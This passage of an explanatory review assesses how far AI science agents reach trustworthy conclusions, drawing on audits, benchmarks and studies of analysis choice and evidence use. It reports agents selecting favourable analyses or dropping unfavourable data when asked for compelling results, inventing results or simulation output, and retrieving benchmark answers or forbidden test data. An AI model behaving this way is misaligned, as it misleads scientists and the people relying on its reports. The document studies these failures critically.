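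Edison Scientific has since tested longer chains of analysis. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the raw data from 20 published biology studies, along with the research objective and instructions on which methods to use. The agents had to reproduce 138 outputs, such as tables of genes that were more active in one group of cells than another. The best of 13 models reproduced 48% of the outputs closely enough to preserve their biological meaning. By October, the best score on the public leaderboard had risen to 52%, achieved by Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Edison Scientific, *BixBench3*, 2026).

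Averaged over the 13 models, agents reproduced 30% of outputs that were one step from the raw data, 44% of those two steps away and 24% of those three or more steps away. Accumulating errors could explain the drop to 24%, but they can't explain why agents did better on outputs two steps away than on those one step away. The size of the raw data is probably part of the reason, since agents scored only 10% on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes.

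Agents also lost marks for stopping early or saving a table in the wrong format, and the published output may itself have been wrong, so these scores don't measure how many claims are false. Still, the agents had expert instructions, and an agent that must also choose its own methods has more ways to fail.

### An independent audit

A developer's own test is useful, but outside researchers have less reason to judge the system favorably. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) examined three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated about radiation biology. They reconstructed each analysis and compared the result with a null model, a simulation of what the data would show by chance. One hypothesis named two genes, so they ran four tests.

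| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random alternatives that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activity of five DNA damage-response genes before radiation predicts how strongly the protein p53 responds | 4 cell lines | Rank correlation −0.40 | 75.6% of 10,000 gene sets | False |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns down one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | r = 0.23 | 34.1% of 10,000 genes | Not supported |
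| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns up another group of genes | The same 16 lines | r = 0.70 | 0.39% of 10,000 genes (p = 0.0039) | Supported |
| A 12-gene signature predicts which prostate cancer patients relapse after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance index 0.613 | 1.7% of 5,000 signatures | Uncertain |

The test of the failed claim worked like this:

1. For each cell line, Nusrat and Nusrat averaged the activity of Kosmos's five genes before radiation.
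2. They measured the p53 response as the average increase in nine genes that p53 controls, six hours after radiation.
3. They ranked the four lines on both measures and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The result was −0.40.
4. They replaced Kosmos's five genes with five random ones and recalculated the correlation, 10,000 times.

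About three-quarters of the random sets gave a correlation at least as strong, whether positive or negative, so Kosmos's genes were no better than randomly chosen ones.

This happened mainly because there were only four cell lines. Four lines can come in 24 orders, and 18 of those (75%) give a correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction. Even a perfect match or a perfect reversal would turn up by chance 2 times in 24 (8%), so no result from this dataset could have met the usual 5% threshold, even if the hypothesis were true. The hypothesis is therefore better described as unsupported than as false, but Kosmos still presented it as an interesting discovery, using data that could not have established it.

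The CDO1 finding is much stronger, though the p-value probably overstates the evidence for it. Of the 10,000 random genes, 39 predicted the response at least as well as CDO1. But Kosmos proposed CDO1 after analysing the same dataset, and a search through thousands of genes would be expected to find a few with correlations this high. Kosmos also drew on published research about the gene, so it may have had better reasons than the correlation alone. Testing CDO1 in a new set of breast cancer cells would help to show whether it does predict the response.

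The prostate signature had mixed results. Its concordance index, the share of patient pairs for which the score correctly predicts who relapses first, was 0.613, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This made it modestly useful and better than most random signatures. But when Nusrat and Nusrat compared hazard ratios, which measure how much the risk of relapse rises with the score, 37% of random signatures did at least as well. They suspect that the 12 genes partly reflect how fast tumour cells divide, as many other sets of genes do.

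The audit has several limits, most of which Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge. They reused the datasets that Kosmos had analysed, so they could catch weak evidence but could not show that a finding holds elsewhere. Their null models treat genes as interchangeable, although the expression levels of genes in the same pathway tend to rise and fall together. Three hypotheses in one field are also far too few to estimate an accuracy rate. One success out of three is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 90%.

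Nobody appears to have published a larger independent audit of Kosmos since then. Its developers have called the system "extremely difficult to benchmark" because of its complexity (Laurent, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025, *Performance of our Platform Agents*).

The developers have, however, checked one Kosmos finding against new data. Kosmos had proposed that neurons in a vulnerable part of the ageing mouse brain lose flippases, proteins that help keep an "eat me" signal hidden inside the cell membrane. Mitchener and colleagues had their own data-analysis agent test the claim five times each on the original data and on another laboratory's mouse data. All ten analyses supported it, though the effect was smaller in the second dataset. Four of five analyses of human Alzheimer's data also supported it. The second dataset is better evidence than the repeated runs on the first, which could all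 share one mistake. These analyses do not show that losing flippases makes the neurons vulnerable, and the developers said they were testing the idea in the laboratory.

### Why volume matters

An AI system can analyse its data perfectly and still produce mostly false findings if most of the hypotheses it tests are false. Suppose it proposes 1,000 hypotheses and 50 of them (5%) are true. The tests detect 80% of real effects (their statistical power) and have a 5% false-positive rate.

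| | True hypotheses | False hypotheses | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 50 | 950 | |
| Pass the first test | 40 | About 48 | 46% |
| Also pass an independent replication | 32 | About 2 | 93% |

Fewer than half of the first round's positive results are real, although nobody has done anything wrong. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) gives the general rule for this kind of test. Most positives are false whenever the share of true hypotheses is below

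false-positive rate / (power + false-positive rate)

With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, this threshold is 0.05/0.85, or 1 in 17. With 35% power it rises to 1 in 8. False positives have outnumbered true ones before, in the "candidate gene" literature, where researchers picked individual genes and looked for links to diseases and traits. The same work's estimate is nearly five false positives for every true one.

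Testing more hypotheses does not in itself change the share of positive results that are real. If a scientist tested only ten hypotheses, each with the same 5% chance of being true, 46% of the positive results would still be real in the long run. But a scientist who can test only ten ideas will usually pick the most plausible ones, while a system that proposes 1,000 has to go further down the list, so a smaller share will probably be true. Someone must also follow up 88 positive results instead of one or two.

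Replication filters out about 45 of the 48 false positives but only eight of the 40 true ones. But this calculation assumes that the second test is independent of the first. If half of the false positives came from a flaw that both tests share, such as a misleading cell line, only about 56% of the replicated findings would be true.

False positives also build up within a single run, as they did with the malaria laboratory's 1,600 drugs. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive in 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, and a more than 99% chance in 100 tests. An average Kosmos run includes 166 data analyses, so it has many chances to produce one.

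Statisticians can correct for multiple testing by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported discoveries. To do this, they need a complete count of the tests, including those that the system tried and dropped.

### Same data, different answers

Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos may make different discoveries in separate runs on the same data, and that the direction of its research depends on how the scientist words the objective. The developers often run it several times on one objective to see which directions it takes. That is a sensible way to explore, but a scientist who publishes only the most exciting run hides the others from the reader.

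Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, repeated an experiment in which 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses on the same market data and disagreed about the results. In their version, 150 Claude agents independently analysed ten years of trading in one investment fund. For the hypothesis about trading volume, the middle half of the agents' estimates of the change spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. The choice between measuring volume in dollars and measuring it in shares explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned a quarter of a point or less.

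Neither way of measuring volume is wrong, but the agents were answering slightly different questions, and a reader who saw only one report would not have known it. Written reviews by other AI agents barely reduced the spread. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it substantially, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. Agreement among AI analysts is therefore weak evidence if they have seen one another's work.

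Some disagreement comes from plain errors. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets and had another AI system check each for validity. About a third failed, some because the agent had made up its results. With neutral instructions, 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's analyses failed, compared with 48% when the prompt strongly encouraged it to search for supporting evidence. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may well make fewer errors. But even the analyses that passed the check sometimes differed on the direction of an effect.

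### Choosing the favourable analysis

Disagreement between analyses is more dangerous if the agent tries several and reports the one with the best result. The 5% false-positive rate holds only for an analysis chosen without regard to its result. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measured what happens when an agent chooses the analysis after looking at the data.

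Researchers simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and 18 outcomes, such as earnings and health six or twelve months later. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The researchers asked AI agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose which outcome, participants and statistical model to use. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant effect in 54% of cases, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. GPT-6-Luna also reported a significant effect of a fake treatment 97% of the time on real data from three published studies.

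An analyst who tested 18 independent outcomes once each and reported the best would find a significant result by chance about 60% of the time (1 − 0.95^18). GPT-6-Luna's rate is far higher, so it probably also searched through subgroups and statistical models. The request for something compelling no doubt encouraged this, but scientists do make such requests. If false hypotheses passed at even the 54% rate in the earlier example, fewer than one in ten positive results would be real.

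Agents do not always choose an analysis because its result is favourable. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 data from a famous minimum-wage study, it kept choosing the same analysis whether or not the result looked favourable. In another test, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it was 2.4 times as likely to choose an analysis when its result was significant.

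One advantage of an AI agent over a human analyst is that researchers can reset it and run it again. Gunsilius and colleagues reran GPT-6-Luna on hundreds of random subsamples of each simulated dataset. The agent chose its original analysis in 10% of the subsamples where that analysis gave a favourable result, but in only 0.3% of the others. The researchers used this ratio to correct the reported p-value, which cut the false-positive rate from 98% to 5%. The corrected test also misses some real effects. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test planned in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, while the corrected test rejected the agent's null hypothesis only 49% of the time.

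The same behaviour has appeared in commercial use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff run A/B experiments, which compare two versions of a product. Some users wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent recommended removing data from unfavourable days. One user asked it to look for valid reasons to drop a date that was keeping the result from reaching statistical significance.

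AI agents may bias results towards a belief they have been given, even when the user doesn't ask for a particular result. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, including whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then reported one. Agents given a belief in the gut-bacteria link reported larger effects than sceptical ones. Results from the two sides were nearly identical in the first round, diverged as the agents chose which models to try next, and diverged further when they chose which one to report.

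Reviewers found little wrong with the individual analyses. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 reports, and in a sample of 40, 78% were passed by most of the human experts on their panel. They saw the chosen analysis summarized in about as much detail as a published paper gives, but not the 99 alternatives. Miao and colleagues propose reporting an "m-value", the probability that another reasonable analysis would give a result at least as extreme. A low m-value would indicate that the reported analysis is unusual, though it could be unusual because it is better than the rest.

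The evidence on whether agents' prior beliefs affect their findings is mixed. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) studied one of the same questions, whether immigration reduces support for social policy. They found that giving agents a prior belief changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. Their agents used newer models and reported many estimates each, whereas Miao and colleagues made each agent pick one out of 100, so a belief could affect the result more. Gunsilius and colleagues also think the latest models resist this kind of steering.

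When Alizadeh and colleagues directly told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Its estimates hardly changed, but it had mostly stopped applying a rule for turning them into a verdict, so a reader could have spotted the problem by comparing the conclusion with the numbers in the same report.

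## Do AI systems change their conclusions when the evidence changes?

A correct conclusion that doesn't come from the data is harder to spot than Claude Code's unsupported verdicts on immigration. Suppose the malaria laboratory gives an AI system its measurements for pyrimethamine, an old malaria drug, and asks which parasite enzyme the drug blocks. A language model can answer correctly without opening the file, because the answer has been in textbooks for decades. It could also guess at random among four options and be right a quarter of the time. Neither approach will help the laboratory much with a compound that nobody has studied.

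To find out where an AI agent's answer came from, researchers can read the record of its steps, or change the evidence and see whether the answer changes.

### Results that agents collect but do not use

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Four domains mainly required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as simulating a molten material. Three required it to form and test hypotheses: identifying a molecule from its spectra, identifying dissolved metals by adding reagents, and working out a hidden electrical circuit from resistance measurements. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, was in between. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, models released in 2024 and 2025.

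The team then coded a sample of traces, the records of what an agent wrote, did and saw during a run:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments to an answer, with a supporting quotation for each label.
2. It then linked the steps. For example, a link could show that a test addressed a certain hypothesis, or that a result contradicted it.
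3. The team searched the resulting diagrams for set patterns. Evidence with no link to any later judgement or hypothesis counted as ignored, and a hypothesis with no link to a test counted as untested.

Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and left a hypothesis untested in 53%. They revised a belief after evidence refuted it in 26% and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in only 7%.

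In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum to check. The simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had a signal from three. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but later attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

That is plainly bad reasoning, but the percentages may overstate how common it is. A trace counts towards the 68% if the agent left a single result unused, and the coding rules count every tool output as evidence, even a list of files. An agent that runs more tools therefore has more chances to be counted as ignoring evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and tended to make the most tool calls, ignored evidence in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. The rate was also highest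 in the procedural domains, where agents did best.

The 26% is a share of all traces, including those where the first hypothesis was right and the agent had nothing to revise. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the detailed results show a revision after refutation in 41% of traces and an unresolved contradiction in 23%, although a passage in the same appendix gives its revision rate as 4%. Experts checked the coding on 25 traces and agreed with about 96% of the labels and links. However, they seem to have judged the model's existing labels rather than labeling the traces independently, which makes agreement more likely.

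The agents' success rates are stronger evidence because they don't depend on this coding. On the hardest versions of the molecule and metal tasks, even the best combination of model and software scored below 60%. The team also started some runs from partway through an earlier attempt. Agents given nearly all of a failed attempt at these tasks recovered at most 12% of the time. This may be partly because a failed attempt at the metals task has already used up some of the sample, but the agents also seem to have trouble abandoning a line of reasoning once it has begun.

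Ríos-García and colleagues also compared two scaffolds, the software that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results. The choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, and the model's reasoning ability for 41.4%. They conclude that better scaffolds will not fix the problem and that developers need to train models to reason differently. If that is right, results from three older models are weak evidence of how current models behave.

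### Reversing the evidence

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested newer models by changing the data. They took 18 multiple-choice questions from an existing benchmark, each with a dataset of measurements from individual cells. For each question, they made one version of the data without the evidence for the answer and another in which the evidence pointed to a different answer. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that each edit had the intended effect. They also shuffled and renamed the cells without changing the evidence, and this rarely changed an answer.

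One question is which of four genes (PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 or PAX7) researchers used as a marker to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. In the original data, PECAM1 is the most specific to endothelial cells. To reverse the evidence, Zhang and Li swapped the PECAM1 and PAX7 values in every cell, so that PAX7 had the endothelial pattern instead. They ran six agents, built on Claude and GPT models, a total of 16 times on each version of the data.

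| Data | Answer the data support | What the 16 runs answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | PECAM1 | All PECAM1 |
| PECAM1 deleted | None | All PECAM1, though three stated that the data could not decide |
| PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | PAX7 | 11 PECAM1, 5 PAX7 |

The agents were 100% accurate on this question by the ordinary measure. Zhang and Li also calculate evidence-grounded accuracy, which gives credit only if the agent answers correctly on the original data, changes its answer or objects when the evidence disappears, and follows the evidence when it is reversed. Three of the 16 runs met this standard, all using Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the test.

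Across all 18 questions, the Claude agents averaged 95% ordinary accuracy and 41% evidence-grounded accuracy. They got 83% right with no data. When the evidence was reversed, they changed their answer to match it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

Keeping the original answer isn't always a mistake. PECAM1 is a standard endothelial marker and PAX7 marks muscle stem cells, so a biologist who opened the altered file would probably suspect that someone had mixed up two columns. Suppose the biologist, before seeing the data, puts the chance of such a mix-up at 1 in 1,000 and the chance that PAX7 really is the better marker at 1 in 10,000. Either would produce the same file, so the mix-up remains ten times as likely, and PECAM1 is still the better answer. The sensible response is to give that answer and report the problem.

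But most of the runs that kept the original answer didn't mention a conflict. When Zhang and Li reversed evidence in ways that look biologically ordinary, such as changing the proportions of cell types, agents followed the reversal only slightly more often (67%). The agents' ratings of their evidence were more informative. Only 13% of runs that kept the original answer claimed that the data fully supported their answer, compared with 84% of runs that followed the reversal.

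The multiple-choice format also lowered the scores. An agent that can rule out three options may reasonably pick the fourth even if its data are missing, but it earns no credit for doing so unless it also objects. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", agents chose it in 57% of the runs with missing evidence and never when the evidence was intact.

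One test used ten of the questions and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while their accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. The agents could therefore analyse the data, and their prior knowledge of the genes had probably been overriding the results. A laboratory could also replace the names in its own analyses, although an agent that can't see the names can't notice that a file is mislabelled.

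These percentages are rough because they come from only 18 questions. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, could plausibly follow reversed evidence from 39% to 80% of the time.

### Updating beliefs by calculation

The reasoning about the mixed-up columns is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence:

new probability of a hypothesis ∝ old probability × probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true

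Suppose a protein is equally likely to belong to class A or class B, and an assay is positive for 80% of class A and 20% of class B. After one positive result, the probability of class A is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 80%. A second positive raises it to 94%, and a negative after that brings it back to 80%.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether language models can update probabilities from experimental results. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave the models the starting probabilities and the formulas linking classes to results. The models therefore had enough information to calculate the correct probabilities after each experiment, called the posterior. They chose experiments, received the results and stated their new probabilities.

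When the models had to answer immediately, by the end they gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than did an exact Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. When current models could reason at length first, they computed the posteriors almost exactly, and Google's Gemma-4-31B matched the program throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so the model has to approximate it with a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes made up the simulation's output. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the Bayesian program.

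These results show that reasoning models can weigh evidence correctly when they are told what each result would mean. Filbry and colleagues suggest that AI systems may no longer need separate software to update their conclusions. That seems right for the calculation, but the malaria laboratory has no table showing how often its assay would look positive if a drug worked by some other route. It would have to estimate those probabilities, and a poor estimate produces a wrong posterior even if the arithmetic is correct. The protein classes were also fictional, so the models had no prior knowledge that could conflict with the data, like the agents that saw only coded gene names.

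A model's probabilities may also change from one conversation to the next. Filbry and colleagues asked models about related future events, such as whether a film would reach different review scores. In separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules of probability more than half the time for almost every model and rule. A model would break one of these rules if it gave the film a better chance of scoring above 95% than above 90%. Within one conversation, Gemini broke the rules in only 10% of cases. Multi-agent systems often divide work between separate conversations, so they would probably benefit from one shared record of how likely each hypothesis is.

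### Choosing experiments better than experts

An agent that ignored its results would also have trouble deciding what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models make that decision on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments for every model.

The comparison group was 24 people with research experience related to the tasks, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. These experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. They then worked with the same coding agent and the same budget of computing and time, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted.

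Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert, so it would need less than half as much computing to get an equally good result. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from only eight tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

The result counts against the idea that current models generally ignore evidence. But some of the lead could come from prior knowledge, because a model that has read thousands of machine-learning papers starts with a good idea of what usually works. *TasteVal* doesn't separate the effect of prior knowledge from that of learning during the task. AI research also gives much faster feedback than biology does.

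Anthropic tested how well Claude Fable 5 judges which research projects are worth starting, which is different from choosing the next experiment within a project. On 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, the model agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time.

### Worlds with unfamiliar laws

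Researchers can also rule out memorized answers by testing an AI system in a virtual world with invented laws of nature. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, built five such worlds, based loosely on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause-and-effect relationships. Each had about five rules unlike those on Earth. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert, a multi-agent system that explored these worlds using three to six simulated instruments. One agent proposed hypotheses, another chose which to test, and a third ran the experiment. The agents repeated this cycle until Albert submitted a theory or 24 hours had passed.

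Albert's results varied with the world and the model. In the chemistry world, it found all five rules when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but only two on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the cause-and-effect world, it found every relationship when it ran on Gemini but missed one on GPT-5.5. In each of the other three worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules, and there were some rules that no model ARIA tried found. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, so today's models would probably find more.

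Albert clearly can discover rules that it has never read about, but ARIA's scoring was generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run. A model with a one-in-three chance of finding all the rules in one run would have a 70% chance of finding them all at least once in three runs (1 − (2/3)^3). ARIA gave no credit for partly correct rules, but it also didn't deduct marks for wrong ones. A theory with five true rules and ten false ones would get full marks, even though a scientist who relied on it would be wrong most of the time.

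In ARIA's early runs, agents could see logs from previous attempts and shared folders, and they sometimes tried to read these instead of working out the rules from new experiments. ARIA points out that this was not irrational, since old logs are useful evidence and a human scientist would read them too. But it made the scores meaningless as a measure of discovery, so ARIA sealed off each run from the others.

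The worlds were also much tidier than a laboratory. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) try to keep some of the messiness of real data. They take a mechanism from a published paper, use it to generate outcomes within an unrelated real dataset, and disguise the scientific terms so that an agent can't recall the answer. The agent analyses the data and writes an explanation. A separate language model then uses only that explanation to predict what would happen under conditions the agent has not seen. This is a sensible way to score an open-ended hypothesis, because differently worded explanations can make the same predictions. Xie and colleagues found a substantial gap between the agents' explanations and the true mechanisms.

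### Designing experiments for a real laboratory

The agents in that test couldn't request new measurements. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) lets agents design their own experiments and scores their conclusions against what a real laboratory found. Its 52 tasks come from published papers, datasets and open laboratory notebooks.

For each task, Wan and Zhu choose a point in the laboratory's records, such as a date before the scientists discovered why an assay was failing. The agent being tested receives a limited budget and the notebooks, raw data and interim conclusions from before that point. It can then describe almost any experiment in ordinary language.

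A second agent acts as the laboratory. It looks up the measured result if the scientists performed the requested experiment, and otherwise runs a program fitted to their data, which covers only conditions close to the recorded ones. About three-quarters of the results agents received came from the records or from programs calibrated on them. When Wan and Zhu hid some real measurements and rebuilt the programs without them, the programs' median error on those measurements was under 3%.

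Finally, the tested agent writes a report, and a third agent compares it with what the laboratory later found. The tested agent earns marks for reaching the correct conclusion and for basing it on evidence gathered during the run. If the report misses any essential point, the agent scores zero for the whole task.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 45.0 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 40.2. Under the all-or-nothing rule, an agent can get a low score even if most of what it wrote was right. Following the original scientists' solution gives a score of 97.8, but that solution benefits from hindsight. No human researchers attempted the tasks under the same conditions, so it is unclear how good a score of 45 is.

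Wan and Zhu also checked whether the agents were using the evidence. Without any budget for experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 passed none of the tasks. In another test, they left the notebooks unchanged but altered the hidden truth, so that the same experiments gave different results. The agent's conclusion followed the new results in eight of the ten cases they could judge. This test resembles Zhang and Li's reversal, but the agents did better, perhaps because there was no famous gene name to suggest the old answer.

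When Claude Opus 5.5 failed, it was usually because it hadn't looked for the right evidence. Of 16 runs that scored zero on tasks requiring experiments, 12 failed because of a decision about experiments, and in seven of those the agent accepted an explanation without running a test that could rule it out. In one task, an assay of sugar in oysters was reading about 30% too low. The agent checked the pipettes with water and decided they were working. It never checked the one-microlitre transfer, where the volume was so small that only about 70% of the sample reached the assay. More money would rarely have helped, since only eight of its 21 failed runs had used at least 90% of the budget, and only two of those eight succeeded when the budget was doubled.

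### Do the findings conflict?

The age of the models explains some of the disagreement, since Ríos-García and colleagues used the oldest ones and reported some of the worst reasoning. It can't explain all of it, because even a single model had mixed results. Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed human experts in *TasteVal*, but it followed reversed evidence in only 59% of runs and failed many of the tasks in TwinLab-Bench.

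These tests mostly measure different abilities. Filbry and colleagues supplied the hypotheses and the meaning of each result, so the models only had to do the calculation. Zhang and Li's questions needed little calculation, but the agent had to accept a dataset that contradicted something it already knew. With the gene names hidden, Claude Opus 5.5 followed the reversed evidence every time. Calculation alone was not enough for the oyster task, because the agent had to doubt an explanation that seemed to fit and think of a measurement that might refute it.

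A scientist should therefore consider the particular question more than an AI system's general ability to respond to evidence. The risk of a wrong conclusion is greatest when the field has a well-known answer that is wrong in this case, or when one explanation looks good enough that the system stops testing. Good science often involves these situations. A protocol that records each change of belief could show when a system has overlooked a contradiction, but it would be less useful for identifying experiments the system never considered.

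People still disagree about how much the reasoning matters. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that the way these agents reach their results cannot justify the knowledge they produce. But their argument is not a good reason to dismiss a finding that people go on to test. An experiment can show whether KIRA6 kills a line of leukaemia cells, however Co-Scientist came to suggest it. The argument is much stronger for conclusions that nobody will check in a laboratory, such as the interpretations in a Kosmos report, because readers must then rely mostly on the reasoning.

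## How can scientists check the work, and at what cost?

Every statement in a Kosmos report links to a notebook or a paper, so a reader can follow the link, rerun the code or try the claim on other data, as well as judge whether the reasoning sounds right. A reader with a laboratory can also test the claim there. These checks differ greatly in cost and in the errors they catch.

### From reading to replication

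| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report | Contradictions, missing controls, conclusions broader than the evidence | Anything the report leaves out or misstates |
| Trace each statement to its code or paper | Invented numbers, citations that don't support the claim, unsuitable methods | Bad data, and analyses that never made it into the record |
| Rerun the analysis | Results that change from run to run, code that doesn't produce the reported number | Mistakes the code makes every time |
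| Test the claim on data the system never saw | Patterns that exist only in the first dataset | Flaws that both datasets share |
| Repeat the experiment | Contaminated samples, swapped tubes, lucky readings | Faults in the laboratory's own materials or methods |
| Have another team replicate it | Errors peculiar to one laboratory | Assumptions that both teams make |

The checks in the table are only roughly in order. A claim that has passed a lower check usually deserves more confidence, but the higher checks can still find errors that the lower ones miss. In a genetics project that Queen and colleagues describe, DiscoveryAgent needed to identify paralogs, which are genes that arose as copies of one ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it counted all genes starting with "CD" as paralogs of one another. Rerunning this code would give the same wrong answer.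 A biologist who traced the claim back to the code could see the problem at once, and an audit later exposed it.

Rerunning an analysis is more informative when someone writes new code for it, as the scientists who assessed Kosmos did. The null-model test from the radiation audit also measures how easily chance could have produced the result.

An agent with internet access may already have seen the data meant to test it. Queen and colleagues had to drop Kosmos from their protein comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's answers online. In an early autonomous run, DiscoveryAgent downloaded test data that it had been instructed to avoid. The team traced the download to a particular round, went back to the state saved before it, tightened the restrictions and ran the later rounds again. In the galaxy project, about 27% of the galaxies in a new test sample turned out to have been in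 the development data. After the team removed these galaxies, the ranking of the models stayed the same.

Another team adds most when it also changes the method. A second laboratory using Vero cells would only have repeated the misleading hydroxychloroquine result.

Ding and colleagues' survey of autonomous research agents uses a different standard, ranking checks in eight tiers by how reliable they are and how hard they are to pass with a wrong answer. Formal proof comes first, followed by tests that run code, then physical experiments and simulations, with a model's judgement of its own work last. This order suits the computational research they study. For a claim about yeast, though, an experiment should surely rank above a code test, because code can pass all its tests and still be analysing data from a contaminated sample.

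### What developers disclose

Outsiders can trace or rerun an analysis only if its developers release enough material. Ding and colleagues screened 125 works and examined 24 runnable systems in detail. Their reporting checklist lists the problem each disclosure is meant to expose and the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept for it.

| Disclosure | Problem it targets | Minimum evidence | Systems that disclosed it |
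|---|---|---|---|
| Where people stepped in | Hidden human labour | A list of the points | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Code | Runs nobody can reproduce | A repository that runs | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Number of attempts and how results were selected | Reporting only the best of many | The number and the selection rule | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Random seeds or execution traces | Runs nobody can reproduce | Material that others can rerun | 9 of 24 (38%) |
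| How the system checked novelty | Overclaimed novelty | The method and a sampled check | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| Source and strength of the baseline | An easy comparison | Its origin and tuning budget | Not measured |
| Independence of the reviewer | A system that grades itself | An evaluator separate from the generator | Not measured |
| Hypotheses registered in advance | Biased choice of problems | A timestamped registration | Not measured |

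Under the checklist, a link to a repository is insufficient without the environment, scripts and data needed to rerun the result. A trace should contain the seed, prompts, tool calls, model and outputs, so a screenshot or a few selected exchanges is not enough. Ding and colleagues could not apply this standard in full in their survey, because they recorded what developers had released without testing whether it ran. The 83% is therefore an upper limit on the share of systems whose published code works for an outsider.

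The sample is mainly software that does AI and machine-learning research, with five systems from neighbouring fields such as chemistry and materials, so it provides little evidence about wet labs. A wet-lab version of the checklist would also need raw instrument readings and a record of which samples and reagents the laboratory used.

Some of the percentages are also uncertain. The second reader, who regraded ten of the systems, agreed with the first 90% of the time about released materials, but only 60% of the time about novelty checks and about result selection. Abstracts rarely mention such details, so readers of the full papers might agree more often. Even so, code is probably much easier to find than the means to reproduce a run.

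### A worked audit trail

An ordinary log can record every command an agent ran without showing why the agent came to believe something. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) addresses this with the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The protocol gives an agent a registry that keeps a separate history for each hypothesis, and tools for adding evidence and changing the probability assigned to it.

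One of their tasks concerned crystals called double perovskites, which contain two different metals that can alternate like a three-dimensional chessboard, form layers or columns, or mix at random. An agent running on GPT-5.5 had to work out which arrangement a particular simulation program favours for each compound, and why. One entry in the registry developed like this:

1. **Hypothesis:** the agent proposed that a difference in the metals' size and bonding could produce the chessboard pattern even when their electric charges were the same. It gave this a probability of 45%.
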